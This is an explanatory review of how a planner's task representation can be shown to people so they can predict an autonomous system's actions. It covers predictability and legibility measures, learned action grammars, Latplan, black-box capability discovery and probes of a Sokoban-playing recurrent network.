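# Showing a planner's learned task representation so that people can predict what it will do

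## Planners, task representations and predictable behaviour

A planner is the part of an autonomous system that chooses a course of action towards a goal. The system can be a household robot, a self-driving vehicle or a software agent that edits files and sends messages. Another part, the executor, turns the plan into movements, commands or tool calls. To choose, the planner needs a task representation, which encodes the states the world can be in, the steps available, what each step requires and brings about, and what counts as finished. A display is any text, picture, animation or speech that designers use to convey the task representation or the resulting plan to a person.

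In classical planning, engineers write the task representation by hand. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, break it into five parts: a list of facts that can be true or false, a set of actions, a starting state, a goal and a cost for each action. Every action has preconditions (facts that must hold before the system can take it) and effects (facts it makes true or false). A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if carrying it out from the starting state reaches the goal. A valid plan is optimal if no other valid plan has a lower total cost.

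### A mug, a fridge and one arm

Suppose a one-armed robot has to put a mug in a closed fridge. Picking up the mug requires an empty gripper and leaves the gripper full. Opening the fridge also requires an empty gripper. Putting the mug in requires the mug to be in the gripper and the door to be open. So the robot has to open the door, then pick up the mug, then put it in. If it picked up the mug first, its gripper wouldn't be free to open the door.

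Many people would pick up the mug first, because they have a second hand. The example comes from *PerceptTwin* (2026), which describes a system that rebuilds a robot's map of a room as a simulation and runs plans in it. The paper includes a user study of whether watching the simulation helps people judge a plan. It explains one result by hypothesising that people expect the mug to come first, but the study did not measure this directly. The hypothesis is plausible because, although the participants knew that the robot had one arm, "pick up" may still have suggested something a two-armed person does. The language models that wrote the plans made a similar mistake. When asked to put a pepper in a cooler, and told that the robot had a single arm, they mostly failed by breaking preconditions.

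A display can print the terms of a hand-written representation, such as "gripper empty", because a person wrote them in words. A neural network that has learned to plan turns each situation into a long list of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers until the resulting actions work, whether or not any of them matches an idea a person would recognise. One number might depend on a mix of "door closed", "arm near the handle" and "bright kitchen". Sreedharan and colleagues warn that such representations may not translate directly into human vocabulary. The designer of a display therefore has to find out whether anything inside the network corresponds to "gripper empty". The network may open the door first for a different reason, for instance because every training demonstration began there.

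### Predictability as a probability

A robot's predictability is the probability that an observer who knows the starting state and the goal assigns to the robot's actual plan. In an example with invented numbers, the observer considers two plans and gives 0.70 to "mug first" and 0.30 to "door first". The robot is going to open the door first, so its predictability is 0.30.

Where would an observer's 0.30 come from? Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, model the observer as someone who expects the robot to be roughly, but not perfectly, efficient:

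P(plan | start, goal) = exp(−β × cost of plan) ÷ the sum of exp(−β × cost) over all plans that reach the goal

The number β sets how much efficiency the observer expects. At zero, every plan looks equally likely. As β grows, the probability of the lowest-cost plan approaches 1. To an observer who thinks the robot has two free hands, going to the door first looks like a wasted trip. If that plan seems to cost 0.85 units more, the formula gives it a probability of 0.30 when β is 1 and 0.07 when β is 3. Expecting a more rational robot makes this observer more confident in the wrong prediction, because the observer is mistaken about what the robot can do.

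Now a screen on the robot shows the line "Needs an empty gripper to open the door". The observer estimates that this line would appear with probability 0.9 if the robot were about to open the door, and 0.1 if it were about to take the mug. To apply Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies each starting probability by the matching figure and rescales the results to add up to one.

| Plan | Before the display | Chance of this display under the plan | Product | After the display |
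|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door first (actual) | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| Mug first | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

The line of text raises predictability from 0.30 to 0.79. For a more sceptical observer, who puts the chances of seeing that text under the two plans at 0.6 and 0.4, predictability rises only to 0.39, and the observer still predicts the mug. A battery indicator is equally likely under both plans, so it would leave predictability at 0.30 however clearly it was drawn.

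Sreedharan and colleagues use the same before-and-after comparison to define useful communication. A set of messages is useful if the robot's plan scores higher under the observer's updated model of the robot than it did before. Choosing corrections to that model so that the plan makes sense is called model reconciliation. In their notation, a model with *k* uncertain preconditions or effects stands for 2 to the power *k* possible models, so an observer unsure of ten details has 1,024 models to consider. Each detail that a display settles halves that number, though most details don't affect the next action.

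In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) compare plans of different lengths by dividing the logarithm of each plan's probability by its number of steps. Values nearer zero are better. The three-step fridge plan scores about −0.40 before the display and −0.08 after it. They also suggest estimating the probabilities by collecting demonstrations of how people would do the task themselves, then adjusting for the moments when people step in to stop or correct the robot. In the fridge case, this could be as simple as asking a hundred people to write down the steps and counting the answers. Pagliarani and colleagues call such estimates proxies and want designers to check them against how well people actually anticipate the robot.

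### After the first few actions

Observers usually see the robot start before they have to predict the rest of its plan. Fisac and colleagues therefore define t-predictability as the probability that an observer, again given the goal, correctly infers all the remaining actions after seeing the first *t*. With *t* = 0, this is ordinary predictability. In the fridge example, only one of the observer's two plans remains possible once the door swings open, so 1-predictability is 1, even for the observer who started at 0.30. But someone standing in the way of the door needed to predict the first action, which 1-predictability doesn't measure.

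A robot can raise its t-predictability by choosing opening moves that make the rest of its plan easier to guess. In one example from the paper, a robot visits five targets. The shortest route starts at target 5, which makes 4 an obvious next stop but leaves the order of 1, 2 and 3 unclear. Starting at target 1 makes the route longer, but an observer can easily guess that the rest will be 2-3-4-5.

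Fisac and colleagues tested this online with 200 people, who watched a robot visit zero, one or two targets and then clicked on the others in the order they expected. People did best when they saw the number of moves the planner had optimised for, although when they saw two moves, the planners optimised for one and for two did not differ significantly. The formula's probabilities correlated with people's actual success rates at 0.87, which is good support for the noisy-efficiency model, at least in a task where efficiency depends only on distance. In a follow-up, 14 people steered a small robot that had to reach certain targets before an autonomous one did. They finished more rounds successfully when the autonomous robot was 1-predictable, and 12 of the 14 preferred it to the shortest-path robot.

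The drawback of the planner built for two moves is that its plans start oddly, and some participants complained of "weird starting points." One participant who had seen fewer than two moves wrote, "I want to beat this robot against a wall." The right *t* depends on when the user has to act, and Fisac and colleagues do not settle how to choose it.

### Legibility and explicability

Predictability is how well an observer who knows a planner's goal can infer its actions. Often the observer doesn't know the goal and has to infer it from the behaviour so far. Legibility measures how quickly and confidently the observer can do this. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) formally distinguished the two in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* and found in experiments that they can conflict.

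A robot's motion can be legible without being predictable. In an example from *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014), two objects stand side by side on a table, and the robot is reaching for the one on the right. Anyone who knew the goal would expect a straight reach, but for the first part of that movement the hand could be heading for either object. If the hand swings out to the right instead, the goal is clear almost at once, but an observer who already knew the goal would find the swing strange. Dragan and Srinivasa compare legible motion with handwriting. People write carefully for others, but nobody expects handwriting that careful in a private diary. Past a certain point, exaggerating the motion confused people and lowered their confidence, so the planner has to keep within a set distance of the expected path.

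The legibility score is the probability that the observer gives to the true goal at each moment, averaged over the whole movement, with early moments counting for more. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) still uses both definitions for robots that meet people in corridors.

It is usually reasonable to assume that people expect a reaching arm to take a short path, but in a task with preconditions the observer may have a different task in mind altogether, as the fridge example shows. Most earlier methods for legible planning gave robot and observer the same task model. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, about 2021) drops that assumption. Its planner has its own task model and a separate estimate of the model the observer uses to interpret the robot. It calculates a plan's cost with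 its own model and the plan's legibility with that estimate.

In their example, a scout robot is in a building full of toxic gas, and its sensors have found obstacles. The commander outside has a map that shows no obstacles and does not know which room the robot is heading for. The robot takes a route that, on the commander's map, points away from the other rooms, even though this means driving over some of the obstacles. Across nine standard planning problems, the legible plans were sometimes very long. With no penalty on length, they averaged about three times the optimal length in a logistics problem and about six times in a block-stacking problem. A strong enough penalty removed nearly all of the excess length, but also nearly all of the gain in legibility. The observers were simulated, so it is unknown whether people would find the plans clearer.

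*Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) defines a plan's explicability as how closely it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and uses a small grid to show how this differs from predictability. If several equally short paths lead to the goal, each is explicable, but the observer cannot tell which one the robot will take. If the robot makes one strange move that leaves only one path, the rest of the plan is predictable, but the plan as a whole is inexplicable. Opening the fridge first is inexplicable to someone who pictures a robot with two arms, but explicable to someone who understands that the gripper must be empty.

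Chakraborti and colleagues measure predictability by counting the ways of finishing the plan that the observer still considers possible. A probability is more informative for judging a display. In the fridge example, the observer's count is two both before and after the message, although the probability rises from 0.30 to 0.79.

### Doing what people expect, without a display

A designer can also leave the observer's beliefs alone and change the plan. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, have the planner minimise

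cost of plan + α × distance from the plan the human expects

where α sets how much expectations count. Their example is a robot that has to darken a bright room. If moving about is hard for it, the cheapest plan may be to break the light bulbs. People would much rather it closed the blinds or used the switch.

The fridge robot could conform as well. It picks up the mug, puts it down by the fridge, opens the door, picks the mug up again and puts it in, which takes five actions instead of three. Suppose each action adds 1 to a plan's score, and the distance is 0 if the first action is the expected one and 1 if it is not. Opening the door first then scores 3 + α and the detour scores 5, so the planner takes the detour once α is above 2. This result depends on the distance measure. If it counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one plan into the other, both plans would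 be two edits away from "pick up, open, put in", and no value of α would favour the detour.

In practice, nobody has the expected plan written down. Zhang and colleagues had people label each of a rover's actions with the task it seemed to serve (collecting, storing or observing), then trained a model to predict the labels. They defined a plan's explicability as the share of its actions with any label. A move that took the rover straight back where it came from would get no label. Chakraborti and colleagues object that this confuses seeing what an action is for with expecting it. They also doubt that expectations learned from a crowd will suit a particular user.

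Besides adding steps, conforming to a person's expectations leaves their misunderstanding uncorrected. Someone who watched the detour may still think the robot can open doors with its hands full, and will be surprised when a task has no conforming plan. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) treats expected behaviour and spoken explanation as two ways to close the gap between the robot's model and what the user thinks that model is. The two are easy to combine. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), a household robot stores, for each action, the set of next actions that the person expects, and explains itself only when its next action is not among them. If the person is puzzled when it heads for the dishwasher, the robot explains that it believes the door is closed and intends to open it.

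### Trust, reliance and faithfulness

A robot that drops every mug is highly predictable, but nobody should trust it to carry mugs. Trust is an attitude, which *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026), following the engineers John Lee and Katrina See, describes as the belief that an agent will help one reach one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is what a person does, such as leaving the robot alone with the fridge. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that people also rely on systems to save time or effort, so a busy person may depend on a robot without trusting it much. Pagliarani and colleagues distinguish trust from trustworthiness, which is how far a system's build, behaviour and signals support appropriate reliance.

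Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's actual reliability. If the robot completes 80 of 100 fridge tasks and its owner expects 95, the owner trusts it too much. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) uses the established terms for the behavioural errors that can result, misuse for relying too much and disuse for relying too little. Appropriate reliance concerns individual cases, and *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on AI tools for lawyers, reduces it to two rates: how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. Researchers often blur the two ideas. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), studies measure calibration and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for example by counting how often users follow the system's advice. A study that reports "calibrated trust" may therefore have measured only behaviour.

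*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review, observes that trust guides reliance when fully understanding the automation is impractical. Prediction is useful as well as trust, because someone who can predict the robot's next step has less need to rely on a general attitude towards it.

How predictable a robot seems to people is worth measuring, but a questionnaire cannot show whether they predict correctly. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people prepare tea orders with a robot that reached for coloured cups. The legible reaches were easier to work with, and people then rated them as more predictable, although the planner had bent them away from the expected path. In a follow-up where nobody had to guess the robot's target, people instead gave the predictable motion the higher rating.

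Faithfulness is the degree to which a display reflects what determines the system's actions. For example, the network that opens the fridge door first only because its training demonstrations did could be given a screen reading "Needs an empty gripper to open the door". An observer relying on the screen would predict correctly as long as the fridge started closed. If someone left the fridge open, the observer would expect the robot to go straight for the mug, but it would still go to the door. An unfaithful display can pass every test on familiar cases, so a test of faithfulness has to change the situation to one where the displayed reason and the real one would lead to different actions.

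### From representation to execution

A display helps users predict what a planner will do only if four steps succeed, and each can fail separately. The display has to show something from the task representation and change what the user believes. The user then has to draw a prediction from those beliefs, and the executor has to do what the plan contains.

| Link | How it can fail | In the fridge example |
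|---|---|---|
| Representation to display | The display omits or misstates what drives the action | The screen cites the gripper, but the network is following a habit |
| Display to beliefs | The user misses, misreads or disbelieves the display | The user reads "pick up" as something two-handed |
| Beliefs to prediction | The user does not work out what follows | The user knows there is one arm and still expects the mug first |
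| Prediction to execution | The executor departs from the plan | The door sticks, and the arm goes for the mug |

A wrong prediction does not show which link failed, so a test must check each one separately. Asking users whether the robot can open the door while holding the mug tests their beliefs, and asking what it will do first tests their predictions. Comparing the log of executed actions with the plan tests the executor. Changing the situation, as with the open fridge, tests whether the display matches the representation. Correct predictions need the same checks because two faults can cancel out. For example, a user who ignores a wrong display and guesses from habit may still be right.

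## Learning a task representation that people can read

A network that learns freely may contain nothing that corresponds to "gripper empty". A designer who can choose the learning method can reduce this problem. The planner can learn a grammar of actions that already have names, or it can learn its own code for the task together with a decoder, a network that turns the code back into pictures. The designer can also leave the planner unchanged and have a separate program infer from its behaviour what it can do, then describe this in words the user has supplied. These methods differ most in what people must provide beforehand and in how closely the display matches the process that picks the next action.

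### A grammar learned from demonstrations

Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *A tale of two explanations*, taught a robot to open medicine bottles from human demonstrations. The demonstrators wore a glove that recorded the pose of the hand and the forces on it, because on video a hand pushing down on a cap looks much like one only resting on it. They opened three bottles: one with a plain cap, one that needs a push and a twist, and one that needs a pinch and a twist. This produced 64 demonstrations, each a sequence of named actions such as approach, grasp, push, twist and pull.

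From these sequences a program built a grammar, much as a linguist might build one from sentences. The grammar is a graph, called an And-Or graph, with two kinds of branching point. An And-node stands for a series of parts that all have to happen, in order. An Or-node stands for a choice between alternatives, each with its own probability. The branches end in single actions. A toy version, with invented probabilities, might look like this:

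- Open the bottle (And-node): approach, grasp, loosen, pull
- Loosen (Or-node): push then twist (0.5), twist only (0.3), or pinch then twist (0.2)

The toy grammar allows exactly three plans. To choose among possible grammars, the program scores each one by

exp(−λ × size of the grammar) × the product of the probabilities it gives to the demonstrations

where λ sets how heavily size counts. A grammar that simply listed every demonstrated sequence would fit the data well but would be large. One that allowed any action at any time would be small but would give each demonstration a tiny probability. The program builds its grammar piece by piece, at each stage adding the fragment that helps most. The result can also generate sequences that nobody demonstrated.

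A touch model adds information about the particular bottle in the gripper, which the grammar doesn't contain. The glove produces 80 numbers (26 for force and 54 for pose) and the robot's gripper produces four, so the two can't be compared directly. One network compresses the glove's 80 numbers into a code of eight. Another, trained on cases where the robot and a person had completed the same action, converts the gripper's four numbers into the same kind of code. A third network uses the code and the current action to assign a probability to each possible next action. In effect, the model estimates what the demonstrators would have done next if their hands had felt similar forces.

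A parser, a program that fits sequences to a grammar, combines the two. In simplified form, it multiplies the grammar's probability for each next action by the touch model's probability and picks the action with the largest product. The grammar's probability comes from a division:

P(next action | actions so far) = P(plans that begin with the actions so far and then this one) ÷ P(plans that begin with the actions so far)

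Every plan in the toy grammar begins with "approach, grasp", so after those two actions the probability of push is 0.5 ÷ 1 = 0.5. Suppose the bottle has a pinch lock and the touch model, again with invented numbers, assigns most of its probability to pinch and pull.

| Next action | Grammar | Touch model | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| Twist | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| Pinch | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.070 |
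| Pull | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |

Push is most likely under the grammar alone and pull is most likely under the touch model alone, but the parser picks pinch. Once the robot has pinched, the parser treats that step as certain and drops every plan with a different action there, so only twist can follow. Even if the touch model then gave pull a probability of 0.9, its product would be zero. The full parser does this for whole sequences by searching a tree of possible plan beginnings.

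Edmonds and colleagues tested the grammar alone, the touch model alone and the combination on five bottles, two of them new to the robot, with 31 attempts per bottle. Across all five bottles, the combination did significantly better than the grammar (χ² = 10.1, p = 0.0015) and the touch model (χ² = 13.0, p < 0.001), which did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.72). If each version made 155 attempts, these values imply that the combination's success rate was at most about 20 percentage points higher than that of either part alone.

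The grammar did slightly better than the touch model on the plain cap from the demonstrations, but the touch model did better on the pinch lock, where the forces carry crucial information. The grammar did about as well on the new bottles as on comparable familiar ones, while the touch model did significantly worse because the new bottles produced different forces.

The grammar is easy to display because people had already named its actions. Edmonds and colleagues showed it as a diagram that followed the robot's progress. They showed the touch model as a picture of the gripper, with red for strong force and green for none. People who had seen the diagram with the video later predicted the robot's actions better than people who had seen only the video, but the touch picture alone made no significant difference.

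But the grammar determines only part of what the robot does. In the worked example, a screen showing the grammar's probabilities would lead a viewer to expect a push, but the robot would pinch. If the screen showed the parser's choice, the viewer would expect the right action but would not see the force reading that decided it. To represent this system faithfully, a display needs to show both components, even if most viewers get little from one of them.

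A grammar also records the order of actions but not the reasons for it. It has no preconditions, so it doesn't represent the fact that pushing releases the lock. If every fridge demonstration began with opening the door, a grammar learned from them would send the robot to the door even when the door was already open. A display could faithfully show that grammar as "Open, pick up, put in", but adding "Needs an empty gripper to open the door" would show a precondition the grammar doesn't contain.

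The method also assumes that the robot has an equivalent for each human action. If a new bottle needs an action that appears in no demonstration, the grammar gives that action zero probability, so somebody has to record and label more demonstrations.

### Latplan: from pictures to bits and back

Labelling actions takes work, and someone has to know in advance what the actions are. In *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space*, Asai and Fukunaga (2017) introduced Latplan (short for latent-space planner), which needs no labels. It learns from pairs of pictures that show a scene before and after some unnamed action. In a longer paper with the same main title, Asai, Kajino and colleagues (2021) improved how Latplan learns actions and tested it on six kinds of picture puzzle.

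One of these is the 8-puzzle, a three-by-three grid of tiles with handwritten digits. A move swaps the 0, which acts as the blank, with a neighbouring tile. Latplan has no built-in representation of tiles, grids or sliding. Asai and colleagues sampled 5,000 before-and-after pairs, about half a percent of the puzzle's 967,680 possible moves, and trained Latplan on 90% of them.

Latplan first learns to turn pictures into bits. An encoder network compresses each picture into a list of numbers, and a decoder network redraws the picture from it. Training adjusts both networks until the copy resembles the original. Such networks normally use fractions, which a classical planner can't handle, so Latplan's training gradually pushes every number towards 0 or 1. Rounding them afterwards would not work, because the decoder would never have learned to draw from zeros and ones.

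Latplan also has to learn actions, so another network sorts the changes between paired pictures into groups and gives each group an arbitrary number. The network's design forces every action into the form that classical planners use, in which an action turns certain bits on, turns others off and leaves the rest alone. Latplan gets the preconditions by applying the same method in reverse, from the later picture to the earlier one. It then writes everything to a file in PDDL, the standard language for describing planning problems, where the facts have names like z16 and z36 and the actions have names like a1 and a4.

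A user supplies two pictures, one of the scrambled tiles and one of the solved grid. The encoder turns each into a list of bits, and Fast Downward, a classical planner, searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the first list to the second. A simulator works out the bits after each action, and the decoder draws a picture of each stage. The example below shows how Latplan might solve a puzzle two moves from its solution. The action names and bits are invented, and only eight bits are shown.

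| Stage | Tiles in the picture, row by row | Eight of the bits |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 4 2 / 3 0 5 / 6 7 8 | 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 |
| After action a17 | 1 0 2 / 3 4 5 / 6 7 8 | 0 0 1 1 1 1 0 1 |
| After action a203 (goal) | 0 1 2 / 3 4 5 / 6 7 8 | 1 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 |

Readers can see from the middle column that the 0 moves up and then left. The right-hand column shows the planner's own plan, which is unreadable. Action a17 turns off the second bit and turns on the fourth and sixth, but we have no reason to think that the second bit means "the 4 is in the top row". Training favours codes from which the decoder can redraw the picture and in which actions have regular effects, and many different codes meet both conditions equally well. For example, swapping the second and seventh bits everywhere, and changing the decoder and the actions to match, would leave every picture and every plan the same.

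The learned bits lack the clear meaning of the facts in a hand-written description. In the description of the 8-puzzle that Asai and Fukunaga give for comparison, sliding a tile up changes four facts: the old gap is no longer empty, the new gap is empty, the tile is no longer in its old place, and it is now in its new one. In one trained version of Latplan, 225 bits changed at some point across the test pictures, although 19 would be enough to number every arrangement of the tiles. A single move flipped seven or eight of these bits on average. This version had 1,665 actions, each listing on average about 59 preconditions and 59 effects, many of them about bits that are always off.

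A Latplan display is therefore a strip of pictures. It comes from the same bits that the planner searches over, so it is tied much more closely to the plan than a caption written afterwards. But the pictures are only as accurate as the learned model. With the best-performing search method, Asai and colleagues got plans for 270 of 280 test problems, and 256 of those plans were valid under the real rules. The other 14 were valid according to Latplan's own file but not in the actual puzzle.

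Takata and Fukunaga print one such plan in *Plausibility-Based Heuristics for Latent Space Classical Planning* (2023). Its seventh picture has two 0 tiles and a smudge that could be a 2, a 3 or a 6. They also tried 60 combinations of training settings on the 8-puzzle, and only three led to valid and shortest plans for all 20 test puzzles. Asai and colleagues had reported the best settings for each puzzle, but picking those requires checking plans against the true rules, which may not be available where a system like Latplan would be most useful.

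Takata and Fukunaga address this by decoding states into pictures during the search and steering the search away from suspicious ones. Sliding a tile only rearranges the dark and light pixels, so a real state should have about the same mix of brightness as the goal picture. With one of the weaker settings, an ordinary search found plans for all 20 puzzles, but only 9 were valid. The same search guided by brightness found 20 valid plans, all as short as possible. On a four-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the number of valid plans rose from at most 2 out of 20 to between 15 and 20. The check is slow, averaging 8.3 hours per problem on a 15-tile puzzle. It also requires the mix of brightness to stay about the same, but in some tasks, such as LightsOut, moves change it. Because the check judges each picture separately, it could miss an illegal jump between two plausible pictures. A display could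 use the same check to mark doubtful pictures for the viewer.

Other errors are harder to see. According to Asai and colleagues, a badly learned action may change bits that have no effect on the picture, and the planner may then add actions to change them back. The viewer would see a detour with no apparent purpose. A little noise can also flip a bit, giving two nearly identical photographs different codes, so the planner treats them as different states. Asai and colleagues reduced this problem by training the bits to stay off unless the picture requires them to be on. Even so, with the settings that gave the most valid plans on the standard 8-puzzle, 39 of 40 plans were valid but only 6 were as short as possible. Someone who expected an efficient planner would have mispredicted many of the rest. With other settings, every valid plan was as short as possible.

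Latplan needs no labels, but producing its training data took a good deal of knowledge. The pairs came from programs that had each puzzle's rules built in and could sample moves evenly. For Sokoban, a box-pushing game, Asai and colleagues first listed every reachable state. A household robot would have to collect its pairs by trying things out. Latplan also assumes that the picture shows everything that matters, which isn't true of a closed fridge, because the camera can't see inside. The goal has to be a complete picture, so a user can't ask only for the top row to be right. Latplan would fail on rotated digits or unfamiliar handwriting, and adding one more block to its block-stacking task means training it again from scratch. So far it has only solved puzzles on a screen, with no executor to turn its actions into movements.

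### Asking what a black-box planner can do

Often the planner already exists, and its owner won't change it or reveal its internal workings. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021) describes such a planner from the outside. The paper's main example is a simple version of the video game Zelda, in which a player must defeat a monster, pick up a key and leave by a door. The planner acts through keystrokes, but a user would learn very little from a list of them, because good and bad players use the same ones. The user wants to know whether the planner can defeat the monster, and under what conditions. Verma and colleagues call such an ability a capability.

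Verma and colleagues' program needs the planner, a simulator in which the planner can act, and a vocabulary from the user. The vocabulary consists of predicates, which are facts with slots for objects, such as "next to the monster" or "at cell 5". Each predicate comes with a test that the program can run on the simulator's state. In a world of blocks, for example, "a is on b" could be true whenever a is higher than b and has the same horizontal position. This test also counts a block two levels up, and Verma and colleagues accept that a user's vocabulary may be imprecise in this way.

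The program gives the planner random tasks and records every state the planner passes through. It translates each state into the user's vocabulary and deletes repeats, so a long walk across the screen may shrink to a single change, such as the player arriving next to the monster. Each remaining change is a candidate capability, and its effects are whatever became true or false. The program then replaces specific objects with placeholders and merges candidates that have the same pattern.

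These descriptions are incomplete because they come from a limited number of recordings. If the monster was alive every time the planner defeated it, the recordings don't show whether it had to be. For each fact, the program considers whether it must be true, must be false, or doesn't matter. It takes two of these possibilities at a time and constructs a test in which they imply different results. To compare "must be alive" with "must not be alive", it puts the player beside a live monster and gives the planner the task of reaching the same situation without the monster. If the planner succeeds, the program rules out "must not be alive" and uses further tests to separate the remaining possibilities.

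The program turns each query into a series of waypoints, which are complete simulator states. The planner tries to get from each waypoint to the next by its own methods, and the program records whether it succeeds. The program can't give the planner a list of capabilities to carry out, because the planner has no command called "defeat the monster" and the keystrokes that achieve a capability vary with the starting position.

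The number of queries can grow quickly. With ten facts and five capabilities, there are 100 entries to settle, because each fact could be a precondition or an effect of each capability. Each entry has up to three pairs of possibilities to compare, which makes up to 300 comparisons, though the recordings rule some out in advance. In tests on four grid-based games, the number of queries increased with grid size. Planners that followed hand-coded rules answered each query faster than planners that searched for a solution, but they usually needed more queries because the waypoints often didn't fit their rules.

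According to the finished description of the monster capability, if the player is in a cell next to a live monster, the player can reach a state in which the monster is dead and its cell is empty. In a user study, people reasoned about the planner faster and more accurately when given such descriptions than when given its keystrokes.

Verma and colleagues prove that the descriptions fit all the recorded behaviour and that the planner can do what they describe. They also prove that, with unlimited random recordings, the program would find every capability that the vocabulary can express. The proofs assume that an action taken in a given state always has the same result, that the planner can see the whole state, and that it can move between any two states that have the same description in the user's vocabulary. An uncrossable river through a room would violate the last assumption if the user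 could only describe the player's position as "in the room".

The main weakness for predicting behaviour is that a capability is something the planner can do, which may not be what it will do next. Someone who reads that a robot can open the fridge and can pick up a mug still doesn't know which it will do first. A capability can also hide intermediate steps. Suppose the one-armed robot starts with the mug in its gripper and the fridge closed, and a query asks for the fridge to be open with the mug still in the gripper at the end. The robot can put the mug down, open the door and pick the mug up again. The query succeeds, so the program would conclude that opening the fridge doesn't require an empty gripper. This correctly describes what the robot can bring about, but a user who relied on it to predict the next movement would be wrong.

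The habit-driven robot would also pass. If a query started with the fridge open and the robot went to the door unnecessarily before putting the mug in, the program would still record a success. The queries change the situation, as a good test of faithfulness should, but they check only whether the robot reached the target state. A tester would also have to look at the robot's path to detect the habit.

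### What people have to supply

| | Grammar and touch model (Edmonds and colleagues) | Latplan (Asai and colleagues) | Capability discovery (Verma and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human input | Action labels for 64 demonstrations, matched robot and human states | Before-and-after pictures, no labels | A vocabulary with a test for each word |
| Other requirements | A glove and force sensors | Even sampling of all possible moves | A simulator the planner can act in |
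| What the user sees | Named actions in order | A picture of each state | Conditions and results in words |
| Fidelity | Shows part of what decides the action, unless the forces appear too | Comes from the planner's own states, but some bits leave no trace in the picture | Matches tested abilities, but omits the route and the planner's preferences |
| Tested on | Five medicine bottles | Six kinds of picture puzzle | Four grid-based games |

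The grammar and Latplan both show a particular plan, so they are better than capability descriptions for helping someone predict the next action. Capability descriptions are more useful for deciding which jobs to give a planner. They also require the least of the planner, which can work in any way as long as it runs in a simulator. Getting that simulator may be the hard part for a household robot, though systems like PerceptTwin, which builds one from the robot's own map, could help.

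None of the three systems generates names that people can understand. Asai and colleagues define a symbol as a name and the thing it refers to. Latplan learns what its symbols refer to, but their names are only numbers, and the viewer has to interpret the pictures. People supply the words for the other two systems before learning starts.

Other research tries to learn the predicates themselves. Besides being more readable, a predicate such as "a is on b" applies to any pair of blocks, whereas Latplan's bits apply only to the scene it trained on. Asai and colleagues survey several earlier systems that start with some symbols and generate others. Methods by Konidaris and colleagues start from named actions and generate the facts that a planner needs in order to use them. Bonet and Geffner's method starts from a graph of numbered states, with a named action on each link, and generates predicates.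 Systems that read written instructions take their words from the text rather than inventing them.

A predicate that a system generates for itself needs a label before it can go on a display. A designer would have to look at the situations where it is true and guess what they have in common. If it is true whenever the fridge door is closed and the arm is near the handle, the designer might label it "door closed", which will look right in every example where the arm is by the fridge. To check the label, the designer needs cases that separate the two readings, such as a closed door with the arm across the room. Verma and colleagues' program constructs tests on the same principle when it works out preconditions.

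## Reading a plan out of a neural network not designed to show one

Verma and colleagues' program treats the planner as a black box. If the planner is a neural network and its owner allows access, a designer can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. Researchers read these by training a probe, a small model that predicts a chosen property from the activations. Even a successful probe can mislead, because it may compute the property itself from other information in the activations, or it may find information that the network contains but doesn't use to choose its actions. Some of the most detailed work on telling these cases apart uses the box-pushing game Sokoban.

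### A box-pushing game and a network with no built-in planner

A Sokoban level is a small grid with walls, four boxes and four targets. The player moves up, down, left or right, and walking into a box pushes it one square. Good play requires looking ahead because the player can't pull boxes. A box pushed into a corner stays there, and the level may become impossible to finish.

The network in these studies is a deep repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, which Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced in *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019). It learned by trial and error, earning 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box pushed onto a target, and losing a little for every time step. It had no built-in simulator of the game or search procedure. The network is recurrent, so it carries a memory from one step to the next. This memory is laid out like the board, with each of the network's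 three layers holding 32 numbers for every square. The network updates the memory three times per move, and researchers call each update a tick.

The DRC solves more levels if it has to stand still before its first move. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports a gain of 4.7% from six such steps. The gain suggests planning, though a large set of learned rules of thumb might also produce it.

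### A probe on every square

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each property has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. They got the correct values by letting the agent play the level to the end and looking back at what it did.

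The probe is linear. For each possible answer, it has 32 weights, one for each number, or activation, that a layer holds for the square. It multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results for each answer and picks the answer with the highest total. In an invented example with three activations instead of 32 and three answers instead of five, the activations at the square are (2, −1, 1).

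| Answer | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Right | (1, 0, 1) | 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 |
| Up | (0, 1, 1) | 0 − 1 + 1 = 0 |
| Never | (−1, −2, 0) | −2 + 2 + 0 = 0 |

The probe answers "right". A real one has only 160 weights, which leaves it little room to solve the puzzle itself.

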